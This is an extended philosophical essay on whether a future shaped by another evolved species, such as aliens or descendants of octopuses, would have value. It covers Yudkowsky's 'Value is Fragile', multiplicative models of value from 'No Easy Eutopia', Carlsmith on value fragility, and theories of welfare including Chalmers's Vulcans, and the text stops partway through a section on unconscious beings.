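# Would a Future Shaped by Another Evolved Species Have Value?

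## What exactly is the question?

Suppose that humans die out or never leave Earth, and another evolved species, such as aliens or the distant descendants of today's octopuses, determines what the future contains. The ethical question is whether that future would have any value. The answer affects how bad human extinction would be. If the other species would use the rest of the universe about as well as we would, our extinction would still be a catastrophe for the people who died in it, but the long-run future would lose much less value than if it were worthless without us.

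In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, claims that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system that shapes it has "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals, such as those by which we judge the abolition of slavery to be an improvement.

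If things go well, Yudkowsky expects the future to contain beings he could never understand, trading goods he cannot imagine. He imagines a critic who pictures a galactic civilisation of agents nothing like us, finding great interest in their own goals. The critic calls it bigotry to object. Yudkowsky replies that he has no objection to such a civilisation, but he disputes that it would arise by itself. He argues that valuable things exist because some goal system that values them works to make them, and that losing even one component of human values may be enough to spoil the whole. In that event he expects a universe full of paperclips, an image taken from the paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a powerful agent whose only goal is worthless to us.

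A paperclip maximiser did not evolve, though. The phrase "any future" covers much more than such machines, including every civilisation that natural selection might produce without us.

### The objection and the split

In a later comment under the essay, Zack M. Davis thought the sentence claimed too much. He began with *Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a novella that started to appear the day after the essay. In it, a human expedition meets two alien species. The Baby-Eaters eat their own infants, but they prize logic and will argue rationally. The Super Happy People want to end suffering and would alter human minds to do it. Neither species got its morals from humans. Yet the human characters don't want the Baby-Eaters' children to be eaten, and Davis pointed out that nobody feels that way about a heap of pebbles that someone is about to scatter.

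Other readers answered that a story is no evidence about real aliens, and one of them took the novella's species as allegories for disagreements among humans. Davis stopped relying on the story but kept his objection. He wrote that octopus lives mean much less to him than human lives but more than tiny paperclips. He expects natural selection to keep producing animals that feel pleasure and pain, and he doesn't think their values after reflection would be "a random utility function", meaning preferences drawn at random from all possible ones. Anyone who disagrees, he argues, faces a sorites problem, like the puzzle of which grain of sand turns a scatter into a heap. They have to say where value ends as we go back through our evolutionary history, and whether *Homo erectus* mattered if chimpanzees don't.

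Davis had also suggested a weaker version of Yudkowsky's sentence. In this version, a future without human morals would seem to us to have gone in arbitrary directions that we do not care about, even if we consider ourselves cosmopolitan. Futures made by AI systems would seem more arbitrary than those made by biological aliens, since the aliens would at least have been shaped by natural selection. Davis was not sure how far this contrast holds, because training AI systems resembles natural selection in some ways.

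The commenter gjm agreed with Davis, except that he preferred "something pleasure-like and something pain-like" to pleasure and pain themselves. He added that the objection contains two claims, which answer different questions. The first question is whether we value the welfare of other intelligent agents, which may depend on whether they have inner workings that resemble our pleasure, pain, hope and fear. The second is whether they share some of our values, which depends on how far the structure of their thinking has converged with ours. Davis's remark about animals that feel bears on the first question, and his remark about idealised values bears on the second.

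According to gjm, the two questions are related. Creatures whose motivation works like ours probably share more of our values, and we may care more about the welfare of creatures who share our values. He compared the reasons for this to an internalised game theory, roughly a disposition to look after those who would look after us. But the two questions could still easily have different answers.

A challenge from another commenter shows why the split is needed. He thought that an octopus future would hold almost nothing for us, and asked how Davis gets from the worth of octopus lives to the worth of a world that octopuses run. The worth of an octopus's life does not settle what octopuses would do with a galaxy. Suppose we came to care about a paperclip maximiser for its own sake. Given the chance, it would still fill the universe with paperclips, not with paperclip maximisers.

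### The terms

A *goal system* is whatever in an agent or a civilisation determines which outcomes it pursues. In a person, this is a mix of drives, habits and convictions. In a civilisation, it presumably also includes laws, markets and the outcome of power struggles. The *species in control* is the one whose goal system determines how a future's resources are used.

Philosophers distinguish *instrumental values*, which are things wanted for what they lead to, from *terminal values*, which are things wanted for their own sake. Most people want money for what it buys, but want their children to be happy for its own sake. Almost any species that builds a civilisation will want energy and tools, so we would learn very little from finding that it shares those wants with us. When Davis and gjm talk about another species sharing our values, terminal values are the ones that matter.

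We need to consider a species' idealised values as well as what it wants today. *Idealised values* are what an agent would value if it knew more, thought longer and reflected well. For example, a voter who supports harsh sentences only because he wrongly believes that they deter crime would drop his support once he learned the facts, so that support isn't part of his idealised values. Yudkowsky's version of this idea for a whole species is called *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). A species in control of a future might have millions of years to think, so the values it would reach through reflection could matter more than the ones it started with. But it could also fail to reflect, or reflect badly, and then its idealised values would be a poor guide to what it did.

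*Welfare* is how well a being's life goes for that being, which is different from whether it gets what it values. A parent who gives up sleep and savings for a sick child acts on a terminal value, and her own life may go worse for it. *Sentience* is the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, relief or delight. It is the usual reason for thinking a creature has welfare, though philosophers disagree about whether welfare requires it.

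A *moral patient* is a being whose welfare or interests matter morally for their own sake. Newborn babies are moral patients even though they can't reason about right and wrong or be held responsible for what they do. So we could owe a creature moral consideration while rejecting its values, which is how the humans in Yudkowsky's novella treat the Baby-Eaters.

### Four cases

Whether the inhabitants of a future are happy and whether they care about the right things are separate questions, which is easy to miss because we usually picture a good future where the answer to both is yes. Near the end of *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky lists what his reader would probably want from a distant civilisation. The list includes sentient beings with enjoyable experiences, as well as variety, learning, discovery, free choice, and a connection to something beyond one's own pleasant feelings. A civilisation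 could have the sentience and enjoyment but lack much of the rest. Answering yes or no to each question gives four cases.

| | Their values resemble ours | Their values are unlike ours |
|---|---|---|
| **They have a welfare** | Descendants of octopuses who make music, do science and enjoy both | Creatures capable of joy and misery who want, above all, to pile every planet into heaps of pebbles |
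| **They have no welfare** | Creatures that make real discoveries and keep their promises, with nobody inside to enjoy any of it | Creatures without feeling that turn all the matter they reach into more of their own eggs |

The unfeeling discoverers are adapted from an example of Yudkowsky's. He imagines an agent with every human value except the value we place on experience, which goes on making genuine discoveries that no one is there to enjoy. He admits that he does not quite know whether such an agent is possible, and even if it is, natural selection might not be able to produce it. The grid shows only which combinations are conceivable, not how likely each one is or how much it would be worth.

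Both axes of the grid are matters of degree. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay brought up the Kzinti, a warlike species from Larry Niven's science fiction. Their ideal world has hierarchies, duels to the death and females who aren't sentient, but also exploration and technology. Where the Kzinti fall between the two columns depends on which of our values we count and how heavily we weigh each one. Real species would probably be hard to place too. Welfare also varies, since a creature might have a narrower or wider range of feeling than we do.

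The grid also describes only the species in control. It leaves out that species' young, the animals it keeps or ignores, and any minds it creates. These *third parties* can have a welfare whatever the species in control is like, and its goal system largely determines how their lives go. The Baby-Eaters' children are third parties, and the adults who run that civilisation might be thriving while most of the suffering in it falls on those with no say in how it is run.

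### What "has value" can mean

Yudkowsky says a future without our morals would contain almost nothing of worth, and Davis says it probably wouldn't be that empty. How much they disagree depends on the comparison each has in mind.

One comparison is with an *empty universe*, a future in which no civilisation exists. To make this comparison, gjm imagined a switch with two settings. Humans go extinct on both, but on one a civilisation of octopuses arises, and on the other no advanced civilisation ever arises again. He would choose the octopuses, and would give something up to get them if he were sure the switch worked. Since humans are gone either way, his choice shows that he thinks the octopuses' future is better than nothing, but not how close it comes to what humans might have done.

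The other comparison is with a *human future*. Suppose an empty universe is worth 0, a good human future is worth 1, and the future under another species is worth *x*. Their future is better than nothing if *x* is above 0, and as good as ours if *x* is about 1. Yudkowsky claims that *x* is close to 0, and a value of 0.001 would be consistent with both his claim and gjm's choice at the switch. Davis's remark that octopus lives count for more than paperclips is also compatible with a very small *x*. To refute the original sentence, Davis needs *x* to be well above 0, which requires either his claim about idealised values or a great deal of welfare. *x* could also be negative, since a galaxy that a civilisation had filled with suffering would be worse than an empty one.

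The value of a human future, the top of the scale, is uncertain. Human morals vary, and one commenter under the essay observed that a future that preserved them might still horrify many of us, even if it were better than a galaxy of paperclips. A "human future" here has to mean one that goes reasonably well, which is not guaranteed.

The scale also presupposes a *standard*. Judging a future by its makers' own standard is too easy a test, since a paperclip maximiser that has finished its work would pass it. We could instead judge by the values we hold now, by our idealised values, or by cosmopolitan value, which means judging from a standpoint that cares about all kinds of minds. Yudkowsky's imagined critic claims to take this cosmopolitan standpoint, and Yudkowsky replies that the critic has not stepped outside human values. Some humans like many varieties of mind, and that liking exists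 in their brains just as much as the tastes they would call provincial. Yudkowsky may be right about where the cosmopolitan standard comes from, but we can still use it, and the number we get for *x* may well depend on whether we do. Some philosophers believe in a standard that holds independently of what any species values. For them, the question is how closely our values and the other species' values match it.

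### In our place or somewhere else

What we should compare another species' future with depends on whether that species follows us or lives far away. If humans vanish and the descendants of octopuses later build a civilisation on Earth, they inherit resources that we would have used. The value lost through our extinction is then the difference between the human future and theirs, or 1 − *x* on the scale above. If nobody followed us, the loss would be 1. But if humans are gone regardless, as at gjm's switch, the human future is no longer possible, so we should compare the octopuses' future with an empty planet.

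If aliens live in a distant galaxy that we could never have reached, their civilisation exists whether or not humans survive, so it does not make up for our loss, however valuable it is. Aliens who could reach the stars we would otherwise have settled are more like the octopuses, since our absence leaves them more to use.

We also have different evidence about the two kinds of species. Octopuses are our distant relatives, and people can study their nervous systems and behaviour now, although their descendants might change beyond recognition before they built a civilisation. We have no aliens to study, but they would also have evolved, and perhaps they would share with us whatever else any species needs to build a civilisation.

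## Why might a future without human values be worthless?

*Value is Fragile* only sketches the case for Yudkowsky's claim, because a full defence would, by his own count, go back through three quarters of his posts on the blog where it appeared. Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humans value many different things for their own sake, and these don't reduce to one another.
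2. Some of these values are critical. A future that lacks just one of them has almost no worth, however well it does on the rest.
3. Valuable things come into being only because some goal system that values them works to make them.
4. A goal system that did not get its values from humans will almost certainly lack at least one of the critical ones.
5. So the future it makes will have almost no worth.

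Yudkowsky needs the fourth step, though he doesn't state it in the essay. In a 2009 comment thread about the essay, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, someone defends the step by arguing that hoping for good values to arise without human inheritance is like hoping a random lottery ticket will win, because the space of possible values is huge and only a small part of it is good.

The evidence for many separate values comes mostly from what people seem to want. The wiki entry *complexity of value* cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures appear to value for their own sake, including life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, freedom and novelty. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter in themselves, would answer that we want the other things on the list for the pleasure they bring. If they are right,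 the value of a future shaped by another species would depend only on how pleasant or unpleasant the experiences in it were.

Good things can arise as by-products, without a goal system that values them. A species might keep its workers happy only because happy workers build faster, and natural selection, which has no values, produced creatures who love music and each other. The claim that good things need such a goal system still sounds plausible, because paperclips don't appear from nowhere for a paperclip maximiser either, as Yudkowsky points out, and if nobody is left who prefers a wonderful universe, nobody will work to bring that preference back.

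In the 2009 thread, the American economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that we judge the path evolution took by the values it gave us, so of course the path looks fortunate. This answer explains why we approve of our own values, but it doesn't show how often natural selection would produce values we approve of, which is what we need to know about another species.

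### Three minds with one value missing

Yudkowsky imagines three minds that each have almost all of human value but lack one part, to show that a single loss can ruin everything.

One mind Yudkowsky describes lacks boredom, by which he means our desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds a single, highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. Any clever agent has to try new things to find out what it is missing, but Yudkowsky argues that this takes only a limited amount of exploring. Suppose a woman moves to a new town for a year and wants the best dinners she can get. She should try many restaurants in the first weeks and then keep going back to the best one, unless further searching is likely to be worthwhile. A perfectly efficient agent with billions of years ahead of it would do the same on a larger scale. Humans go on wanting new things well past that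 point. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, says that evolution may have given us boredom to make us explore, but that we now explore for its own sake.

Another mind wants the feelings that humans enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these. This mind has turned itself into what philosophers call an experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies such feelings.

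The remaining mind is the unfeeling discoverer from the grid of four cases, which makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys.

Yudkowsky is easier to agree with about the discoverer than about the other two, because those two are enjoying themselves, perhaps enormously. A hedonist might count a galaxy full of them among the best possible outcomes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* reports that various friends of his endorse endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine. It also cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific ways of being slightly different from us. Someone who looks for the most damaging deletions will find some, but they tell us little about how much value a typical small difference would destroy.

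Yudkowsky returned to the argument in a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), and in a longer version, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. Both are about designing AI systems, and the shorter one recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as the starting point for any later reflection. Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* quotes a comparison from the longer one. Yudkowsky's phone number has ten digits, but a caller who dials nine of them correctly may not reach a person who is 90% similar to him.

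The phone number comparison makes the idea clear, but it isn't evidence that value behaves this way. Phone companies have no reason to give neighbouring numbers to similar people. Many other things, such as a stew with the wrong herb, get only slightly worse when one part is wrong.

### Adding or multiplying

Whether a future without human values would be worthless depends largely on how the parts of value combine. Suppose, for illustration, that a future's worth depends on ten dimensions, such as happiness, freedom and novelty, each scored from 0 to 1. We could average the scores or multiply them.

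| | Averaged | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| All ten dimensions at 0.8 | 0.8 | about 0.11 |
| Nine dimensions at 1 and one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

If a species scores zero on one of the ten dimensions, a tenth of the value is lost if we average the scores, and all of it is lost if we multiply them. Multiplying also means that a species that scores fairly well on every dimension loses most of the value. It would have to score about 0.93 on all ten to keep half.

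Yudkowsky's own view seems to be a mixture. He writes that more than one "single blow", meaning the loss of one value, would destroy all value, but that not every blow would. Perhaps a few critical dimensions multiply everything else, while the others only add to the total. Losing sentience might then leave nothing of value, while losing humour might reduce the total only slightly. If so, when we judge another species, which of our values it lacks matters far more than how many it shares.

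Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, apply the multiplying model to humanity's own future. They work at Forethought, which researches how the long-run future might go. Their standard is the *best feasible future*, the outcome if things went as well as in the luckiest one in 10,000 cases. They call a future with at least 90% of that future's value a *eutopia*, and one with at least half *mostly-great*.

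They define these fractions using gambles. Eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if a fifty-fifty gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than that other future for certain. Small fractions are therefore strong claims. If an octopus civilisation were worth 3% of a human eutopia, we should prefer a 4% chance of the eutopia and a 96% chance of extinction with no successors to a guaranteed octopus civilisation.

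In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, a future's value is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034. The model treats a future at the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible one. That future is worth about 0.48, and the model implies that only about 1.5% of futures reach half that value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person who has friends, money and good physical health but suffers from severe depression. Depression is all that separates this person's life from the best lives, but their wellbeing may be closer to that of someone with an ordinary life.

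Independence is a big assumption, and it may well fail for evolved species. If a civilisation that scores well on one factor tends to score well on the others, multiplying the scores lowers the average value less. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, the average rises from about 0.03 to about 0.17. Finding out whether curiosity, affection and pleasure go together in evolved minds would take evidence from biology, which a toy model can't provide.

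The paper also has an argument that doesn't need the toy model. A moral view is *fussy*, in the paper's terms, if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and *easygoing* if it counts many. Suppose value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value. The best way of using a galaxy might also be far better than nearly every other way.

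A view on which value has a ceiling can also be hard to satisfy. If it counts good and bad things separately, a civilisation that spends even a very small share of its resources on bad things can miss a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

The same argument applies to futures shaped by humans. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a *common-sense utopia* of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with war over and nature restored, and argues that even this could lose most of the value we might have achieved. If a future shaped by octopuses would fall far short of the best possible future, a typical human one might too, and the gap between those two could be smaller than the gap between the octopus future and the best one.

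A future can also fall far short of the best one without being worthless. A comment in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* (2026) warns against thinking of such futures as barren or neutral, since our own world with all the pain removed might also be worth only a tiny fraction of the best future. Yudkowsky has in mind a bleaker future, so dull that we wouldn't mourn its loss. *No Easy Eutopia* doesn't support that view. It sets zero value at the extinction of humanity without "a morally valuable successor", which leaves open whether octopuses could be one.

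### Fragility between any two agents

Yudkowsky writes about human values in particular, but Carlsmith brings out a more general idea. In its general form, the claim of *value fragility* is that if any two agents' idealised values differ slightly, and one of them optimises the future extremely hard for its own values, the other should expect the result to have little worth. This applies in both directions, so if we should expect little worth in a future the octopuses optimise, they should expect the same of one we optimise.

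Hard optimisation matters here because a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people aim at the measure (Goodhart's law). Writers on AI risk call the relevant version *extremal Goodhart* because it concerns what happens at the extremes.

Suppose that humans value friendship and another species values time spent in company. In a village, almost any change that increases one also increases the other. But a species that can design minds and settle galaxies has many more options, and the one with the most company might be an enormous warehouse of minds that are packed side by side, always awake, and indifferent to one another. This would be the best possible future by the other species' standard, but it would contain no friendship.

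Carlsmith describes how slightly wrong values and the right ones rank a limited set of options similarly, but diverge over the far larger set that extreme optimisation searches. Once the two rankings are completely unrelated, an option's being the best by the wrong values is no evidence of how good it is by the right ones. We should then expect it to be about as good as an option picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to most of us.

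Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive. He says it needs a much fuller explanation of when and why the rankings diverge. The warehouse, for instance, is no longer the best option if the other species also wants its companions to know and like each other. The argument is also much weaker if nobody optimises very hard, because a species that used its power moderately might stay among the options where its values and ours still agree.

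A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?* thought that relentless pursuit of one goal requires a single agent with an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. An evolved civilisation might instead consist of many groups that limit one another. Carlsmith's answer to this kind of hope is that rivalry alone doesn't produce anything good. For example, competition between a group that wants staples and a group that wants thumbtacks would produce only a mix of staples and thumbtacks.

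As stated, the argument also applies to humans whose values differ from one another. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but if they controlled the whole universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, and negative utilitarians might prefer it to contain nobody. Carlsmith suggests that even classical utilitarians could split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, each of which would find the others' universe nearly worthless. Selfishness makes people's values diverge further, since each person wants a good life for themselves.

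One could avoid distrusting other humans by claiming that humans would come to agree if they reflected well. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without something like it, a person who took the fragility of value completely seriously would trust nobody else with the future. She would not even trust her later self, because reading a book or falling in love might change her values.

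Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He expects that a great many humans, even ruling the universe alone, would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. If he's right, something must weaken the argument in the human case, perhaps our shared biology or the fact that most of our wants are easy to satisfy. Whatever it is, another evolved species could have some of it too.

### Does the argument prove too much?

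Hanson was still unconvinced sixteen years after the exchange in the comments. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Hanson reads them, they argue that even if we know how selection or training formed a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in new conditions. For example, nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream or have sex with contraception. He also reads them as arguing that joy and other valuable states are rare among possible minds, so no process of selection or training is likely to produce them.

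Hanson objects that this reasoning proves "way too much" because it also applies to our own descendants. They too will change through natural selection and something like training, so it implies that they won't be happy or have anything of value in their lives. He thinks that joy is probably common, and that a mind's past is probably some guide to what it will want.

Some people told Hanson that AI systems are different because they may change faster, or because human desires are harder to reshape. He replies that culture already changes human values quickly and makes us quite pliable.

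A commenter under the review gives a better answer, which is that good values can last if beings who have them deliberately create others who have them. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will sooner or later stop it from working, but a competent engineer can still improve the design. On this reading, the argument counts against a future in which nobody who cares about our values guides the changes, and our descendants can avoid that.

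I think would be too generous to call the matter settled, since the reply has a price.

The commenter accepts that unguided drift would ruin a human future too, and nobody guided much of the cultural change in our history. Humans wouldn't guide another evolved species at all. But natural selection differs from random changes to a blueprint because it discards designs that fail to survive and reproduce. The designs that remain may or may not include the things we care about.

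### Evolved species and arbitrary goal systems

An evolved species can have only the goal systems that natural selection can produce and keep, a much smaller set than all possible goal systems. The lottery comparison instead assumes that the species draws its values from the full set. Yudkowsky reasons similarly when he says that the vast majority of possible optimisers would explore for a while and then repeat the best thing they had found.

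A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?* objected to the phrase "vast majority" because, if two equally likely mutations compete and one drives the other extinct, the winner should count for far more than the loser. The commenter also guessed that mutation could more easily produce a creature that keeps exploring than one that explores for a while and stops. The guess may be wrong, but it shows how a trait that is rare among possible minds could be common among evolved ones.

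Yudkowsky concedes in *In Praise of Boredom* that evolved aliens "might, or might not" acquire roughly our kind of boredom. So the example of a mind that replays one experience forever may apply to some evolved species, but we can't use it to dismiss them all.

Another commenter in the 2009 thread went further, arguing that human values are only details of how evolution gets creatures to reproduce, so they could be recreated if lost. The commenter compared them to the roughly 8,000 parts of the method that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, used to judge positions. If those parts were lost, programmers could work out new ones from the aim of winning at chess. Someone replied that if Deep Blue had loved the original parts for their own sake, a new set that won just as many games would not comfort it. Evolved aliens might likewise have drives that serve reproduction as well as ours do but that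 we may not care about.

An outcome can be likely even when it makes up a small share of the possibilities. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, points out that only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, yet flight evolved. Wings helped animals survive and breed. If affection or curiosity helps in the same way wherever intelligence evolves, natural selection could produce it repeatedly too. This argument doesn't apply to values that were accidents of our own history. Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage that Hanson quotes, remark that most evolved aliens probably wouldn't want a large prime number of stones in every home. Some of our values may look just as arbitrary to another species, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

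The argument supports the claim that if an evolved species lacks something critical and optimises the universe very hard, its future could be worth almost nothing by our values, even if the species shares most of them. It doesn't establish how many evolved species would lack something critical. Its conclusion about the endlessly repeated experience and the experience machine also depends on giving almost no weight to how much the mind enjoys its existence.

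## Does another species' welfare count in its own right?

A mind that replays one wonderful experience until the end of time is still enjoying itself. Whether that enjoyment gives its future any value depends on what welfare is and whether we count the welfare of non-human beings.

The claim that we share welfare with another species can mean two things. It can mean that its members have states of the same kind as our pleasure and pain. This is a claim about their minds, and it is true or false whether or not anybody cares about them. It can also mean that their welfare belongs in the same moral sum as ours, so that a gain for one of them makes the world better just as a gain for one of us would. This is a moral claim, and studying their brains could not establish it.

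One commenter under *Value is Fragile* imagined octopuses outliving us and building a civilisation with art, music and science. He agreed that this would be great for the octopuses, but he thought such a future would contain nothing of value because no humans would be left to value it. A being could also have a welfare that counts without feeling anything like our pleasure. If getting what you want is good for you, an alien's life might still go well or badly even if it never enjoys anything.

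Another species' welfare can also count in its own right but for less than ours. Davis would be discounting octopus welfare in this way if he gave less weight to an equally intense pain because an octopus felt it. But he could care less about octopus lives than human ones and still weigh everyone's welfare by the same rule, if his reason is that an octopus has less to gain or lose.

### Three aliens and four theories

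We can imagine three intelligent aliens. The joyful alien enjoys its life. The unfeeling alien consciously sees colours and follows arguments, but nothing feels good or bad to it. The unconscious alien talks, plans and builds, but has no experiences. Which of them have a welfare depends on the theory of welfare we accept.

If *hedonists* are right that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, the joyful alien has a welfare and the other two have none. It doesn't matter that the joyful alien isn't human, since an hour of equal delight is worth the same to anyone. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers rejects hedonism because of the experience machine thought experiment. Two beings could have exactly the same experiences, but their lives may not go equally well if one has real friends and the other only seems to.

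Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when its owner gets what they want. The theory seems well suited to aliens because it makes what is good for them depend on their own desires. A species that wants pebbles heaped in a certain way does well when they are heaped that way.

But almost nobody accepts the theory in this simple form. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* cites an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want them to recover. You never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without your knowing. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes your own life go better. One remedy is to say that a satisfied desire benefits you only if you are aware that what you wanted has happened. On that view, if machines finish the pebble heaps after the whole species has died, the heaps benefit nobody.

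Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, defends a different restriction, which he takes from the philosophers Sumner and Heathwood, that only *attitudinal* desires bear on welfare. You have an attitudinal desire only for what attracts you, such as something you look forward to, whereas you have a *behavioural* desire for whatever you are motivated to bring about. Someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness does what she wants in the behavioural sense, but she still gives something up. Mogensen argues that attitudinal desires involve a positive emotion, or at least a tendency to have one. If he is right, an alien without any emotions would gain nothing by achieving its goals.

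*Objective list theorists* hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for you in themselves. The unfeeling alien could know a great deal. It seems the unconscious alien could too, unless only conscious beings can really know things or have friends, which Chalmers regards as contestable. Other versions of the theory say these things are good for you only if you also care about them, and the unfeeling alien might fail that test.

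A list that humans drew up may also fit other species badly. Most octopuses live alone, so if friendship is on every species' list, the descendants of octopuses might score poorly however content they were. If we take friendship off their list, we need to explain why the list differs between species.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot supplied one in *Natural Goodness* (2001). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) classes her theory as ethical naturalism, roughly the view that moral facts are facts about the natural world. According to *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, she takes the good of an organism to be the way of living characteristic of its species. *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism* notes that "species" has its everyday sense here, not the technical sense used in evolutionary biology.

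Michael Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, extends the idea to other rational species. Cats have four legs, so a cat with three has a defect, even if most cats have lost a leg. Thompson thinks the standards for reasoning about what to do can vary between species in the same way. One species might reason only about how to satisfy its appetites. Another, which he calls Hobbesian, might also look after its long-term interests but have no reason to be just. A human who broke every promise that didn't serve their interests would be defective, but a member of the Hobbesian species who did the same would not.

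On Foot's view, all three aliens have a good, and so does a cherry tree. It is doubtful that this good is welfare in the ordinary sense, because a honeybee that fails to dance is defective even if the failure does it no harm. We also don't have to promote everything that is good for some living thing, such as a tapeworm's settling in someone's gut. So we can use Foot's theory to judge whether an alien is living well as the kind of creature it is, but we need a further reason to add its flourishing to the same sum as ours.

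| Does it have a welfare? | Joyful alien | Unfeeling alien | Unconscious alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes | No | No |
| Desire theory, behavioural desires | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Desire theory, attitudinal desires | Yes | Only if it has emotions that feel neither good nor bad | Only if emotions can be unconscious |
| Objective list | Yes | Yes, unless the goods require caring about them | Yes, unless the goods require consciousness |
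| Species-relative flourishing | It has a good | It has a good | It has a good, as a tree does |

If another species can feel joy, the theories of welfare agree that it has a welfare, so we can conclude this without choosing between them.

### Chalmers's Vulcans

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers used the name *Vulcans* for conscious beings that have no emotions, unlike the *Star Trek* aliens they are named after, who control theirs. His Vulcans may want to advance science or help their families, but they don't feel good or bad about whether they succeed. As far as he knows, no human is like this. The nearest case he mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain and feels little or no fear or sadness, but has plenty of good feelings.

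Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, and wrong to kill a planet of Vulcans to save one ordinary human. He concludes that Vulcans are moral patients and that their lives matter about as much as ours. But he would let a runaway trolley kill five *zombies*, imaginary beings that act like humans but have no consciousness, to save one conscious human.

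Chalmers adds an argument about humans whose feelings are all very faint. If their lives matter as much as anyone's, it is strange that removing the last trace of feeling should make a person stop mattering altogether. But if their lives matter only a fraction as much, people with a narrow emotional range matter less than the rest of us, which Chalmers finds monstrous. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that all beings with feelings matter equally and that beings without them don't matter at all. Someone could avoid it by letting moral status fade gradually with the capacity for feeling, but would then have to accept that people with fainter feelings matter less.

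Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that only beings who can feel pleasure or displeasure are moral patients. He agrees that killing a Vulcan to save time would be monstrous, but says the same of destroying a rainforest, which isn't a moral patient. We may object to destroying a rainforest because of what it means to beings who are moral patients. Chalmers replies that we can imagine a Vulcan whose death affects nobody else, and killing it still seems about as bad as killing a human. The comparison with rainforests seems to fail, because a Vulcan nobody would miss could still have been halfway through something it thought important.

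Smithies is more persuasive when he describes a simpler creature, the Blob, which drifts along the bottom of an ocean. It sees red things and thinks "That is red", but it doesn't care whether red things are there, or whether it goes on existing. It is conscious, but it is hard to say how we could help or harm it. Smithies appeals to the philosopher Peter Railton's *resonance constraint*, the principle that nothing can be good for someone unless it connects in some way with what they would find attractive, at least if they were rational and well informed. Chalmers is unsure about a blob that has only flashes of sensation, but he is inclined to count any creature that can consciously think.

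Unlike the Blob, most Vulcans pursue goals, but Smithies doubts that they have the sort of desires that matter. In his view, wanting something for its own sake gives you a reason to act only because you are disposed to feel pleasure or displeasure about it. He compares Vulcans to the man in the philosopher Warren Quinn's example, who has an urge to turn on radios but no interest in hearing anything. Chalmers answers that a Vulcan scientist has a much better reason to turn on her instruments, because she judges that science is important. He also cites neuroscientists who distinguish the brain's systems for wanting and for liking, and who argue that either can work without the other. Those findings make it plausible that a Vulcan could be motivated, but they don't show that its success would be good for it, which is what Smithies disputes.

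*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a blog post written after a talk by Chalmers, takes a position between theirs. On this view, a Vulcan's life may contain nothing good or bad in itself, but this lack could leave the Vulcan worse off than it might have been. If we could give Vulcans feelings, we would have strong moral reasons to do so.

If that is right, a Vulcan can be a moral patient even though its welfare never rises above zero. Killing one could be gravely wrong, but creating a billion of them would add no welfare to the universe. Chalmers's thought experiments are about whether we may kill Vulcans who already exist, so they don't show how much better a galaxy of Vulcans would be than an empty one. The forum post *would you kill a vulcan to save a shrimp* raises the possibility that experiences without pleasure or pain matter too, in which case adding up the pleasure and pain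 in a future would leave out part of its value.

Evolution may never produce a species of Vulcans, conscious beings that never feel good or bad. Chalmers thinks such feelings are among the oldest forms of consciousness, so nearly every conscious animal probably has them.

### Could an unconscious species matter?

Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, finds that thinking about Vulcans creates pressure to give up altogether the requirement that a being be conscious to matter. If a Vulcan matters because it has projects it wants to complete, an unconscious alien with the same projects seems to matter too.

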